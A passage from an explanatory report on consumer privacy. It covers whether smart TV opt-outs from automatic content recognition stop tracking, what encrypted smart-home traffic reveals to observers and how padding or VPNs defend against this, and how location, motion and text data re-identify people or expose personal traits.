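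The Northeastern team ran the largest test. *Watching the Watchers* covers 12 televisions from ten manufacturers, with eight operating systems that account for about 95% of the American market. An automated system played the same material on each set in ten ways, with ACR allowed and refused. It ran 5,943 experiments, an average of about 25 for each combination of television, playback method and ACR setting. The Verge reported the results in November 2026, before the paper's publication in a 2027 conference volume.

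Most of the sets stopped sending data to the suspected ACR servers after an opt-out, but those running three of the systems did not:

| Operating system | Anselmi and colleagues, 2024 | Côté, 2026 | Northeastern, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tizen (Samsung) | Stopped | Stopped | Fell but continued |
| webOS (LG) | Stopped | Stopped | Not among those that continued |
| Google TV (Sony, TCL, Hisense) | Not tested | Stopped or fell sharply on Sony; unclear on TCL and Hisense | Not among those that continued |
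| Fire TV (Amazon, Panasonic) | Not tested | Unclear | Not among those that continued |
| Roku OS | Not tested | Unclear | Continued on The Roku Channel |
| Vizio OS | Not tested | Unclear | No change |
| VIDAA (Hisense) | Not tested | Unclear | Not among those that continued |

The brands in brackets are those that Côté tested. The Northeastern team used its own selection, including a TCL set that runs Roku OS.

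The studies may disagree about Samsung partly because of different models and dates, and probably also because of their methods. Anselmi and colleagues looked only at servers with "acr" in their names, and they acknowledge that this may not work for every manufacturer. The Northeastern team played controlled material and identified the servers whose traffic responded to it. They could therefore have detected a Samsung server without "acr" in its name, which Anselmi and colleagues would have missed.

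Côté's Samsung result has a similar limitation. The graph shows that traffic to one server during a Netflix session disappeared after the opt-out, but Anselmi and colleagues think that server receives logs, not fingerprints. The setting clearly had an effect, but given the Northeastern result, which covered antenna, Samsung's own streaming channels and HDMI, it would be too optimistic to conclude that it stopped all tracking.

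On both sets with Roku OS, ACR still applied to The Roku Channel, Roku's own streaming service, after the opt-out. This fits Roku's policy, under which, according to anoni.net, switching off ACR does not affect data about content that people stream over the internet. Roku also keeps the data it collected before the opt-out and may still share it. TCL's menus disclose the exception for The Roku Channel, but those on Roku's own television do not.

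### What encrypted traffic cannot prove

Almost all the traffic to the suspected ACR servers in the Northeastern study was encrypted. The researchers could see the destination, timing and size of messages, which are the basis of traffic analysis, but not their contents.

A Vizio spokesperson denied that the remaining traffic was ACR data and described it as routine diagnostic and performance information. If that is true, the opt-out made no difference because that traffic never contained viewing data. The way the researchers chose the servers is some evidence against this, since ordinary diagnostics should not depend much on which programme is playing. But diagnostics could still vary with the input or picture quality, so the measurements can't rule out Vizio's explanation.

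A lack of visible automatic content recognition (ACR) traffic is not conclusive either, because a manufacturer can send viewing data to the same server as software updates and account information, leaving an observer no separate traffic to watch. Côté saw no clear change in the TCL set's traffic when the ACR setting changed, but this could mean that the setting failed, that it worked but the change was hidden among other traffic, or that the set had sent little ACR data in the first place.

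Samsung told The Verge that opting out immediately stops new collection and that the company deletes earlier viewing data from its servers. Network measurements cast some doubt on the first claim. No one outside the company can check the second, because these measurements don't show what happens to data after they reach its servers.

Researchers can get much stronger evidence by examining the software on the set, as Werneck did. But Werneck examined one version of the software on one model, and a later update could change what the software does.

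### The wrong switch on VIDAA

Werneck's findings and the Northeastern results seem to contradict each other, but they concern different settings. According to headlines about Werneck's work, Hisense sets continue tracking after the owner turns off personalised advertising. In the Northeastern results, VIDAA was not among the systems with continuing traffic.

Werneck's set kept sending fingerprints after Werneck turned off "Personalised Ads". It stopped only when Werneck withdrew consent to the "Enhanced Viewing Service", VIDAA's name for ACR. The Northeastern team opted out of ACR, which on VIDAA presumably means the same service, so the two results are compatible. Côté's test does not contradict either result, because RTINGS could not isolate the traffic on its VIDAA set.

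Even with the correct opt-out setting, the tracking program kept running in the background on Werneck's television, although it sent no data. Werneck warns that an update or a newly ticked box could make it start sending data again.

An owner could easily make the same mistake on other brands. ACR is called "Viewing Information Services" on Samsung sets, "Interactive Service" on TCL, "Viewing Data" on Vizio and "Samba Interactive TV" on Sony. On the sets that RTINGS tested, Hisense and TCL also offered ACR as a way to improve the picture and sound, without clearly explaining whether the same data could be used for advertising.

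Some televisions make it difficult to refuse tracking. Owners of the Vizio model who declined to share activity data lost all the apps, and those who had already agreed had to reset the whole television to withdraw. On the Roku set, testers first found automatic content recognition (ACR) mentioned in a privacy policy linked from a screen about voice control. They had to select "I understand" on that screen to continue the setup.

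The manufacturers describe their defaults more favourably. The Verge asked 11 makers of televisions and streaming devices 17 yes-or-no questions, and seven answered. Samsung, LG and Amazon said ACR is off by default, and Roku said the same of its equivalent feature in the United States. TCL attributed ACR to the operating system's provider or other companies' software. Hisense did not respond after five attempts, and Sony, Panasonic and Vizio answered none of the questions.

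Amazon's reply is hard to reconcile with what RTINGS found on an Amazon television in July 2026. Two settings that Côté links to ACR, "Device Usage Data" and "Collect App and Over-The-Air Data", were on by default. Amazon may have changed the defaults before it replied in November, or it may not count these settings as ACR. An owner would have to look in the menu to see whether they are on.

Disconnecting the television from the internet is a more reliable protection. After setup, all the sets that RTINGS tested could still work as a screen for HDMI devices. Blocking individual servers is less dependable, because some of them may also deliver updates or support the apps.

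People who still want streaming then need another device, and its maker may collect viewing data instead. Apple told The Verge that its Apple TV 4K does not use ACR. O'Keeffe considers it more compartmentalised than the other streaming devices in the test. Its TV app can still use viewing information from connected services if the owner agrees. A Roku box came with much the same terms as the Roku television.

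### From Vizio to Texas

Regulators first took on ACR in a major case against Vizio. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and the state of New Jersey accused the company of collecting viewing histories from 11 million televisions without consent and selling them. In February 2017, Vizio agreed to pay $2.2 million and to give people clearer information and a way to refuse. In 2026, an owner who changed their mind about a new Vizio set still had to reset it.

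In December 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued Samsung, LG, Sony, Hisense and TCL. He alleged that they had collected viewing data through ACR and profited from it without proper consent. A court soon issued a temporary restraining order against Hisense. In January 2026 a judge issued one against Samsung, but withdrew it the next day.

Samsung settled in February 2026. It must obtain express consent from Texans before it collects or processes their ACR data, and it agreed to revise its privacy notices and consent screens. LG reached an agreement in May that requires informed consent, a pop-up notice when its televisions update and "a clear and simple way to opt out". The cases against Sony, Hisense and TCL were still pending on 11 May.

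The settlements address how companies ask for consent, which was a problem in the RTINGS tests. It is less clear that they remedy traffic that continues after someone refuses. RTINGS found that Samsung's setting had a visible effect, but O'Keeffe cautions against attributing this to the Texas agreement, and Anselmi and colleagues had seen the same effect two years earlier. LG meanwhile faces new legal action, according to TechRadar's *LG faces legal action over alleged smart TV spying*.

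In its announcements, Texas also doesn't promise the new consent screens to owners outside the state. A manufacturer could send the same update to every television it supports or limit it to Texas, much as Ring doesn't offer face recognition in Illinois.

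## What encrypted device traffic reveals in transmission

The television studies relied largely on metadata, or facts about a message rather than its contents. This kind of traffic analysis often works even better on simpler devices. A door lock does little besides lock and unlock, so a burst of data from it has few possible explanations.

### What encryption leaves visible

A device on home Wi-Fi usually encrypts its data twice. It encrypts each message for the device company's server, typically with TLS, the protocol that also protects online banking. Wi-Fi adds a second layer of encryption between the device and the router. Neither layer hides when the device sends a message or roughly how long the message is. Some addresses must also stay readable so the network can deliver the data.

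What an observer sees depends on where they are:

| Observer | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour with a Wi-Fi receiver | Each device's hardware address; size and time of its messages | Contents; which server receives them |
| Internet provider | The server's address; size and time of messages; often the server names that devices look up | Contents; the devices' hardware addresses |
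| Phone app on the home network | Names and identifiers that other devices announce | Messages between those devices and their servers |

The first three bytes of a device's hardware address often identify its manufacturer, so a neighbour can start with a fairly good guess about which devices are in the house.

### From a burst of data to a bedtime

Apthorpe, Reisman and Feamster showed in *A Smart Home is No Castle* (2017) how an internet provider could infer someone's habits from metadata. They recorded the traffic of four devices in a laboratory home, including a Sense sleep monitor.

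The internet provider first sorts the home's traffic by server. The router sends all of it out under one public address, which hides the individual devices, but a sleep monitor and a camera contact different servers. Next, the provider works out which device produced each stream. The Sense sleep monitor, for example, looked up server names ending in "hello.is", the domain of its maker, Hello. Identifying a device can itself be intrusive, for instance if it is a blood sugar monitor.

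Finally, the provider plots the amount of data over time. On one night, the Sense's traffic peaked at 12:30, when the user turned off the light and went to bed. It peaked again at 6:30, when the user got up briefly, and at 9:15, when the user got up for the day. Other nights showed similar peaks. A few weeks of such recordings would give the provider the user's sleeping routine.

A rise in encrypted traffic can reveal how someone is using a device if the device has a single purpose, whereas a laptop's traffic can rise for many reasons. Even then, the metadata may reveal an action without revealing its result. A Belkin WeMo switch produced a burst of traffic whenever someone pressed it, but the traffic rate alone didn't show whether the power was now on or off. The burst appeared even when the user pressed the physical button, because the switch reports its state to the server so that the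 phone app can display it.

### Peek-a-Boo and the door lock

In *Peek-a-Boo*, Acar, Fereidooni and colleagues (2018) automated the analysis of encrypted device traffic for an observer within radio range. They trained software on traffic from 22 devices that used Wi-Fi or the short-range radio systems ZigBee and Bluetooth Low Energy. The attacker needs example traffic from the same brand and type of device as the victim's.

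The attack has four stages. The software first identified ZigBee devices with 93% accuracy, which earlier work had already done for the other two systems. It then detected whether a device was active, with an average F1 score of 91%, which penalises both missed events and false alarms. Next, it identified the device's action or state with a score of 94%. Finally, it combined the states of several devices to infer what a person was doing, such as walking between rooms or leaving home, with 93% to 100% accuracy.

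Some of these figures are based on very little data. The software detected the lock's activity perfectly, but its ability to tell locking from unlocking was tested on only five samples, and it got one wrong. The last stage was tested on just 12 recordings, two for each kind of activity.

Errors also accumulate, as Acar and colleagues point out, because a correct final answer requires every stage to be right. If we treat the scores as independent probabilities, which is only a rough guide, the chance of getting all four right for someone walking through the home is

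0.93 × 0.91 × 0.94 × 0.95 ≈ 0.76.

That is still quite high, but only one person at a time used the test home.

### Whether the accuracy survives in a busy home

*WiFinger* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retested the Peek-a-Boo method on ten devices with 31 kinds of event, mostly commands. The training examples came from a laboratory and the test examples from a home where a laptop and a television used the same network. The method found 96% of events when it only had to distinguish one event from silence. It found 49% when it had to track all of a device's events in a continuous stream, and only 48% of its reports in that test were correct.

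Much of the difference comes from how researchers run the test. Earlier studies often gave the software samples already cut to contain one event each. A real observer has to find where each event begins, and a false detection can make the software skip part of the next event. Even the best Wi-Fi receiver in the study missed 15% to 20% of packets, the small units in which networks send data.

Li and colleagues then built WiFinger, a method that copes with these problems. It looks for the sequence of packets that each event produces, even when some packets are missing. For example, switching on a smart bulb ideally produces a packet of 254 bytes to the bulb, one of 333 bytes back and another of 129 bytes to the bulb. Switching it off makes the first two packets one byte longer. On average, WiFinger found 85% of events, and 95% of its reports were correct. These averages leave out several events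 whose traffic was too similar to tell apart.

So the older method's poor result doesn't mean a busy home is safe. But WiFinger tracked many events on each device, not several devices acting at once. Simultaneous activity shouldn't confuse a neighbour much, because hardware addresses identify which device each packet belongs to, although a crowded channel might cause more packet loss. Having several people at home is probably a bigger obstacle. Acar and colleagues expected this to cause errors in the last stage but didn't measure how many.

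Roszeitis, Burgiel and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors*, tried a much simpler attack in a real flat. For three weeks, they recorded its traffic with three Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers. They used basic scripts and no machine learning. Steady laptop traffic showed when the resident was working, and traffic from the television and games console showed when the evening began. The phone's signal strength at the three receivers roughly showed its movements between rooms.

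One evening, two unfamiliar phones appeared, one at 21:00 and the other at 22:00. Their traffic dropped around 2:00, one became active at 4:00, and both left at about 11:45. Roszeitis and colleagues concluded that one guest had woken in the night. That is plausible, but phones also fetch data while their owners sleep. The guests were bystanders, like visitors whose bodies disturb a Wi-Fi signal, but their own phones revealed their presence.

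The resident's phone revealed more than any smart device, and the simple method couldn't detect whether the light bulbs were on. The receivers were in the flat's own living room, so a neighbour behind a thicker wall might get a weaker signal. More alarmingly, companion apps sent the home's Wi-Fi password unencrypted during installation. A neighbour recording at that moment could then join the network.

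### What devices announce inside the home

Joining the network gives access to information that outsiders don't get. Devices regularly announce themselves to each other so that, for instance, a phone can find a television to play a video on. *In the Room Where It Happens* (Girish, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studied these announcements using 93 devices in a laboratory, 2,335 Android apps and data from 3,860 households.

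Many devices disclosed their model, their hardware address or another permanent identifier. Some speakers used names their owners had chosen, which can include a person's name and a room. TP-Link devices answered queries with their latitude and longitude in plain text. A few products disclosed less. A GE microwave, for example, put random characters in its network name each time.

About 9% of the apps searched the home network for devices, mostly to control one, but some sent what they found to remote servers. The app for a Blueair air purifier uploaded the purifier's hardware address with the phone's approximate location and advertising ID. A user can reset the advertising ID, but the company can link the new one to the old through the purifier's address, which stays the same. 28 apps uploaded the router's hardware address, which online databases can often convert into a street-level location.

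Third-party code inside an app can do this too, sometimes without the app developer's knowledge. The rewards app Lucky Time contained code that messaged every address in a range that home networks commonly use, whether or not a device was there. The app later disappeared from Google's store.

Among 2,814 households whose devices announced one type of long identifier, that identifier alone singled out 94%. How long the identifier would keep singling out households is less clear, because the median household supplied under an hour of data.

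NYU's *New research reveals alarming privacy and security threats in Smart Homes* (2023) quotes David Choffnes, one of the researchers, as saying that "nearly any company" can learn what devices are in a home. His statement describes what is possible more accurately than what most apps did. A test app the team built for Android 13 could find other devices without asking the user for permission, whereas Apple's system required both the user's consent and Apple's approval.

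### Sending data at a constant rate

The most thorough way to hide activity from an internet provider is to keep traffic constant by filling the gaps with dummy data. The provider then can't tell when someone with a sleep monitor went to bed, although the server's address may still reveal that they have one.

Apthorpe, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Keeping the Smart Home Private with Smart(er) IoT Traffic Shaping*, found that this took about 40 kilobytes a second of extra traffic at the router, or 104 gigabytes a month, which they called excessive for all but the most generous data allowances. A year earlier, Apthorpe, Reisman and colleagues (2017), in *Spying on the Smart Home*, had considered the same rate acceptable for many homes. It equals about 35 hours of high-definition streaming a month, so whether it is acceptable depends largely on the household's internet contract. A lower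 rate uses less data but delays messages, which is more of a problem for a voice assistant than for a thermometer.

### Hiding real activity among false bursts

The 2018 paper proposes a method called stochastic traffic padding, which uses less bandwidth. The router pads the traffic from every real activity to the same size and duration, and sends identical false bursts at random times. An observer sees all the bursts but can't tell which are real.

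Let p be the chance that someone uses the device in a given period, and q the chance that the router adds a false burst in a period when nobody does. The share of bursts that are real is

c = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)q).

This is also how often an observer with no other information would be right in treating a burst as real. Suppose that a family uses its door lock in 10 of every 1,000 minutes, so p is 0.01, and that each padded burst takes 10 kilobytes:

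| Chance of a false burst (q) | Real bursts | False bursts | Observer is right | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100 KB |
| 1% | 10 | about 10 | 50% | 200 KB |
| 10% | 10 | 99 | 9% | 1,090 KB |
| 100% | 10 | 990 | 1% | 10,000 KB |

The first few false bursts help the most, and the last row amounts to constant padding. Apthorpe and colleagues replayed 12 hours of real traffic from three devices through their system. To bring the observer down to 10%, a sleep monitor needed 1.4 times its normal traffic, an Amazon Echo 4.7 times and a WeMo switch 6.2 times. These devices send so little that the extra data for all three would total about 70 megabytes a month. The method adds no delay, because it makes each burst large enough to carry the real message at once.

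The observer still learns which minutes were truly quiet and can also count bursts. In the second row of the table, the lock produces 20 bursts per 1,000 minutes when the family is at home and 10 when it is on holiday. After a week, the difference would be obvious unless the router added more false bursts to compensate.

Habits that involve several devices are another problem for false traffic, since people rarely run the dryer before the washing machine and an attacker could notice the wrong order. Apthorpe and colleagues suggest padding the whole home's traffic as one stream and imitating the timing of real use. *I Still See You* (2024), however, argues more generally that an attacker may be able to recognise random false traffic, and puts the extra traffic for several related methods at 97% to 199%.

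Padding at the router does nothing against a neighbour, who picks up the Wi-Fi signal before the router can alter it. For that, the device itself has to disguise its traffic. Li and colleagues simulated three ways of doing so:

- Dummy packets barely affected WiFinger, although they increased traffic between two and more than ten times.
- Random delays defeated it on long exchanges, but made those commands take 7 to 30 seconds longer. They hardly protected short commands.
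- Adding 1 to 100 random bytes to each packet stopped it for about 10% more data. Adding only 1 to 5 bytes failed once the attacker allowed for small differences in size.

The larger padding adds only 10% more data, and Li and colleagues recommend it as the first line of defence. But it probably hides less than this result implies. WiFinger depends on exact packet sizes, whereas the sleep monitor exposed its user's behaviour through a simple rise in traffic, which this padding wouldn't conceal. A neighbour might no longer be able to tell whether the switch had been turned on or off, but could still see that someone had used it.

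### Tunnels and separate networks

A virtual private network (VPN) sends all of a home's traffic in one encrypted stream to the VPN company's server, which forwards it. This hides the destinations from the internet provider and adds almost no data, but it causes a slight delay. Apthorpe and colleagues identify three cases in which the internet provider can still infer activity: the home has only one device, its devices are active at different times, or one device, such as a camera, sends far more data than the rest.

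A VPN makes it harder for an observer to separate devices that are active at the same time, because the tunnel hides the addresses that would distinguish them, but this protection isn't dependable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) describes TrafficSpy, a method that uses a statistical model to separate the mixed traffic inside a VPN and expose habits. The VPN company can also see the traffic as it leaves the tunnel, so the household has to trust that company instead of its internet provider.

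A household can also put its smart devices on a separate network, such as the guest network that many routers offer. If the router blocks traffic between that network and the main one, apps on the family's phones can't receive the devices' announcements. This uses no extra data and adds no noticeable delay, but it may stop a phone from finding the television or controlling a lamp directly. Devices on the guest network may still receive each other's announcements, and the provider and the neighbours can still see the same traffic patterns. None of these studies measured how much exposure this prevents, so the benefit is inferred from how networks work.

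### What the company still receives

None of the padding or tunnelling methods reduces what the device's manufacturer learns. In Apthorpe and colleagues' system, the VPN server discards the false bursts and forwards only the real messages. If a manufacturer built the padding into its devices, its own servers would have to discard the false bursts, or the service would fill up with false activity.

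Encryption has the same limit, since it is designed to let the intended recipient read the message. An internet provider has to guess a 12:30 bedtime from a spike in traffic, but the maker of a sleep monitor receives the sensor's readings and the account they belong to. It can keep both for as long as its policy and the law allow.

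## How behaviour reveals identity and personal traits

Software has to infer activities from the numerical readings a manufacturer receives, and then a routine from those activities, before the readings can reveal much about a person.

### From readings to a routine

Activity recognition is the use of sensor data to work out what a person is doing. For example, a phone in a trouser pocket might measure acceleration and rotation 50 times a second. The software first cuts this stream into windows, usually a few seconds long. A five-second window holds 250 readings on each of six channels, or 1,500 numbers.

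Next, the software reduces each window to features, a short list of numbers that describe it. The minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of each of the six channels would make 30 features, and the rhythm of the movement could be another. A phone on a table barely registers any change, whereas a phone carried by someone walking registers about two jolts a second.

A classifier then gives each window a label, such as "walking" or "cycling". Developers train it on windows with known labels, so it learns which features go with which activity. Neural networks can also learn their own features from the raw readings. Some developers now use foundation models, large networks that they train once on many recordings and then apply to different tasks. *Foundation models for movement data* (Bräuer, Cauchi and Strodthoff, 2026) compared four of these with conventional models on 19 tasks.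 Neither type was consistently better at recognising activities, and no model identified sleep stages much better than chance.

Finally, the software joins the labels. It drops unlikely ones, such as a single window of "cycling" in the middle of a walk, merges the rest into episodes and adds times and places. Simple rules work well for this. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, define a person's home as where they appear most often between 22:00 and 6:00, and their workplace as where they appear most often between 9:00 and 17:00. The rule would swap home and workplace for a night nurse, but it suits most people. After a few weeks, the log shows when someone leaves for work, how they travel and which nights they spend elsewhere.

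### How many bits identify a person

Re-identification, or linking an unnamed record to a person, depends on how many bits of information the record contains. One bit halves the number of candidates, so singling out one person among N takes log2(N) bits. That is about 16 bits for 50,000 people and 33 for the world's population.

A fact that fits one person in k supplies log2(k) bits. Suppose that an observer is looking for someone in a town of 50,000:

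| What the observer learns | Fits | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in a certain neighbourhood | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 500 |
| Works in a certain district | 1 in 50 | 5.6 | 10 |
| Goes to the gym at 7:00 on Tuesdays | 1 in 20 | 4.3 | 1 or 2 |

These facts add up to 16.6 bits, and none of them is a secret.

Bits can be added only if the facts are independent. If everyone in that neighbourhood worked in the same district, knowing the district would add nothing. The number of bits also varies from person to person, because many people share ordinary patterns and a few have very rare ones. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, criticise the popular rule that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth, because it assumes that every pattern is equally common. In their model, data with an average of 40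 bits could identify from 45% to 99% of the world's population, depending on the mix of common and rare patterns.

### A few places and times

The best-known measurement of this kind, *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013), used 15 months of phone location data on 1.5 million people. The data gave each person's position only by the hour and to the nearest phone antenna, yet four points were enough to single out 95% of people. Singling out one person among 1.5 million takes about 20.5 bits, so each point must have supplied at least five bits on average.

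Making the data coarser did little to prevent people from being singled out. De Montjoye and colleagues found that uniqueness falls with roughly the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times as coarse would still single out about 80% as many people.

Mishra and colleagues tested a more recent public dataset, which covers 100,000 people in Japan over 75 days and was published with the real locations and dates hidden. They compared the density of the recorded points with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, and Nagoya matched almost perfectly. To find the dates, they looked for weekdays on which people behaved as if they were on holiday. One was a Tuesday, and the full pattern fitted only the autumn of 2019, when Japan had a holiday for the emperor's enthronement. Activity also dropped sharply on the day Typhoon Hagibis hit the country.

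In the study, an observer who knew one place and time for each person could single out about 13% of people, and an observer who knew two could single out 97%. When the observer knew the times less precisely, two points were still enough to single out between 75% and 90%. The combination of home and workplace was unique for 68% of people, and adding one more place they visited regularly raised this to 91%.

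All of these figures measure uniqueness, not identification. Mishra and colleagues deliberately did not try to name anyone. To name someone, an observer would need to know the right places and times from another source, such as a receipt or a social media post.

*Health Data in an Open World* (2017) summarises a long-running dispute about samples. Someone outside a sample may have the same data as a person who is unique within it. Nagoya has more than two million inhabitants, so two points that fit only one of the 100,000 people in the data could fit others in the city. But this offers little protection to someone whom the observer already knows to be in the data, because the only match must be that person.

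Larger datasets leave less doubt about whether someone else shares a person's data points. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* estimates that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million, with a lower bound of 22%. The range is wide, but even 22% is more than four times the 5% risk that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

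### Head and hand movements in virtual reality

Body movements can identify people without any record of where they go. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) analysed recordings that 55,541 players of the virtual reality game Beat Saber had uploaded to a public leaderboard. Players slice approaching blocks with a sword in each hand, while the headset and two hand controllers record their position and orientation between 60 and 144 times a second.

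The method is the same as in activity recognition, except that the label is a person. Nair and colleagues described the movement in the second before and the second after each cut with the same five statistics as in the phone example. They added details about the block and the cut, for a total of 232 features. They trained the classifier on five minutes of play per person and tested it on other sessions, nearly always from a different day. It identified the right player 94.33% of the time from 100 seconds of play, 73.20% from ten seconds and 48% from two. Random guessing would succeed about once in 55,000 attempts.

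Much of the information that identifies a player comes from their build. The eight most important features, which largely reflect height and arm length, supplied about 12 bits, enough to tell about 4,000 people apart. That would narrow 55,541 players to about 14 candidates. The roughly four more bits needed to identify one player have to come mainly from how people move.

The task was easier in some ways because the players were all doing the same thing and many were enthusiasts with well-practised movements. The classifier identified over 99.5% of those with 100 or more recordings but was much less accurate for those with five or fewer. It also chose from a closed set of known players, as in the Wi-Fi experiment in Karlsruhe. The result is good evidence that a game company could recognise a regular player using a new account, but much weaker evidence that a stranger could be picked out of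 the general public.

### Later dates and larger crowds

Unlike fingerprints, habits change over time, which can affect how well behaviour identifies someone. *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (2024) reports that a gap of one to seven weeks between the training and test recordings affects how identifiable people are. Several short sessions also identified people better than fewer long ones, probably because they capture more of a person's normal variation. In an eight-week experiment, *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025) found that continuous retraining made identification more stable. The experiment had only 15 participants, so it can't show how well this works in a large group. Still, a company that collects behavioural data from its customers every week could use retraining to keep its profiles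 up to date.

Longer gaps in time are less of an obstacle to identifying people from their writing. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, split Reddit users' comments into two sets, at least a year apart, and treated each set as a separate account. Language models summarised the comments, searched for similar accounts and compared the likeliest pairs. When set so that 99% of its proposed matches were correct, the system matched a third of 5,000 users to the right account among 10,000. An older statistical method, which used only the forums where people posted, matched almost none.

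Accuracy also depends on the size of the group, so results from small tests can be very misleading. Rocher and colleagues give the example of a technique that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. Their model predicts that it would identify only 21% in a group of 10,000. The decline varies greatly between techniques. The researchers forecast that one face recognition system could use a single photograph to pick the right person out of everyone on Earth 62% of the time, whereas recognising authors by their writing style becomes much less reliable beyond 100 to 1,000 people.

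Lermen and colleagues had more success with text because their system also reads what people say about their jobs, cities and hobbies. They tried to match LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. With 1,000 candidate accounts, the system found 68% of the matches, and with 89,000 it still found 55%. In both cases, 90% of its answers were correct.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were probably easier to find than most. The users had linked to LinkedIn from their forum profiles, which was the only reason the researchers knew the right answers. The researchers removed the links and names before the test, but someone who takes care to stay anonymous would presumably reveal less. Every LinkedIn profile in the test also had a matching account, whereas a real searcher would often look for one that doesn't exist.

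### Guessing traits from text, phones and footsteps

A company can learn a lot about someone without finding out who they are. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) is the first comprehensive study of whether language models can infer personal attributes from text. It found that they could, on a scale not possible before. Two common defences, removing identifying details from the text and training the models to behave responsibly, didn't work. For example, a remark about a tram stop or a school holiday can suggest where the writer lives even if the text names no city. A model can search millions of accounts, at little cost, for the same clues a good investigator would notice.

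Tests may overstate how well models infer personal attributes. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) points out that most of these tests use clean text or pictures that contain clues to a fixed list of attributes. Most real behaviour is noisier and often has nothing to do with those attributes.

Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, therefore used people's own phones. They built an app that collected ten photos, the current location, and up to 5,000 contacts and 5,000 calendar entries, with the owner's permission. Two openly available language models made guesses about each owner, and the system selected five. The 465 participants then rated them:

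| Participant's rating | Share of guesses |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Some of the guesses were very personal. The system inferred that one person took a particular drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and another's calendar contained an ultrasound appointment that suggested a pregnancy. From the names of organisations in someone's contacts, it inferred that they were probably a Mormon. Nearly a quarter of the guesses concerned "you or someone close to you", so granting a permission can also expose friends and relatives who never agreed to it.

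Radway and colleagues describe the accuracy as a lower bound, since an advertising company would have far more data and computing power. That is plausible, but their system had the advantage of choosing the five guesses that seemed most likely to be right, some as broad as living in a suburb. An insurer that wants to know whether each customer has diabetes can't choose its questions so freely.

Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, tried to predict whether people had particular health conditions from step counts alone. Given one person with a condition and one without, their model gave the person with the condition a higher score 73% of the time on average across 21 conditions, where chance would be 50%. The figure was 85% for diabetes, 83% for heart failure and 66% for depression. A much simpler statistical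 model averaged 71%, so a company would hardly need advanced AI to make such predictions.

Age probably explains part of this. Older people tend to walk less and are more likely to have diabetes or heart failure, so a model that mostly detects age would predict both fairly well. That would make the model less useful to a doctor, but an insurer might not care why the score was high.

Wu and colleagues' own results make it hard to accept their claim that step counts are "inherently privacy-preserving" because they contain less detail than raw motion data. This is especially so because Android apps can work out step counts without permission.

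Location histories reveal some traits more clearly than others. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) describes a test that used 18 features of people's movements, such as how far they travelled and how often they returned to the same places. Income was the easiest trait to infer, while the others could be inferred only weakly. Earlier methods generally needed many examples of people whose traits were already known, but *HiCoTraj* (2025) presents a way for a language model to infer demographic traits from location histories without training on such examples. Motion sensor data can also reveal demographic traits. When Bräuer and colleagues used the foundation models without adapting them to each task, the models were best at inferring these traits.

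### Wrong guesses and the people they affect

Income was the clearest trait in the location histories, but wrong assumptions about it were the most common cause of wrong guesses in the phone study, accounting for a third of them. These results are compatible because the phone app had only the current location and often judged income by the wealth of the neighbourhood. Almost 29% of the participants earned under $25,000 a year, compared with about 8% of Americans, which probably made these errors more common.

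Such an assumption is wrong for people who differ from their neighbours, such as a cleaner who rents a room in a rich suburb. The system also based several guesses on one participant's location. It inferred liberal views from the neighbourhood's voting history, then cited the area's reputation for diversity to support a guess that the person might be part of the LGBTQ+ community. Because both guesses depend on the same location, they don't confirm each other, and both may be wrong if the person is unlike the neighbours.

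Unusual people are also easier to single out. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019) reports that in card payment records, people with high incomes were 1.7 times as likely to be unique as people with low incomes, and women 1.2 times as likely as men. The suggested reason is that both groups visited a wider variety of shops. An average can therefore hide a much more exposed group. Rocher and colleagues similarly note that a system that is right 99% of the time may repeatedly fail the same 1% of people.

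Rare conditions cause a different problem, because most of the people a model flags may not have the condition. About 1% of the people in Wu and colleagues' data had emphysema, a lung disease. Given one person with emphysema and one without, the model ranked the person with it as more likely to have it 80% of the time. Such a model might flag 70% of the people who have the disease and 25% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 people, it would then flag 7 of the 10 with emphysema and about 248 of the 990 without it, so fewer than 3% of the people flagged would have the disease. The rest could pay more for insurance because of an illness they don't have, and they couldn't correct the mistake unless someone told them about it.

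In the phone study, participants felt comfortable with 66% of the system's accurate guesses about them but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. One participant, whose income the system had overestimated, wrote "I am so broke" and worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe the estimate. Others didn't mind mistakes that flattered them.

### Why removing names is not enough

Deleting names and phone numbers leaves the pattern of behaviour intact, and a long pattern contains more than enough information to identify someone. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by around 650,000 users, replacing their identities with pseudonyms. Journalists soon identified one woman from her searches.

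The information needed to identify someone in a dataset often comes from an unexpected source. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how researchers recovered the cab numbers in a published set of New York taxi trips. Paparazzi photographs of celebrities getting into cabs often show the cab number, so anyone could look up where the celebrity went.

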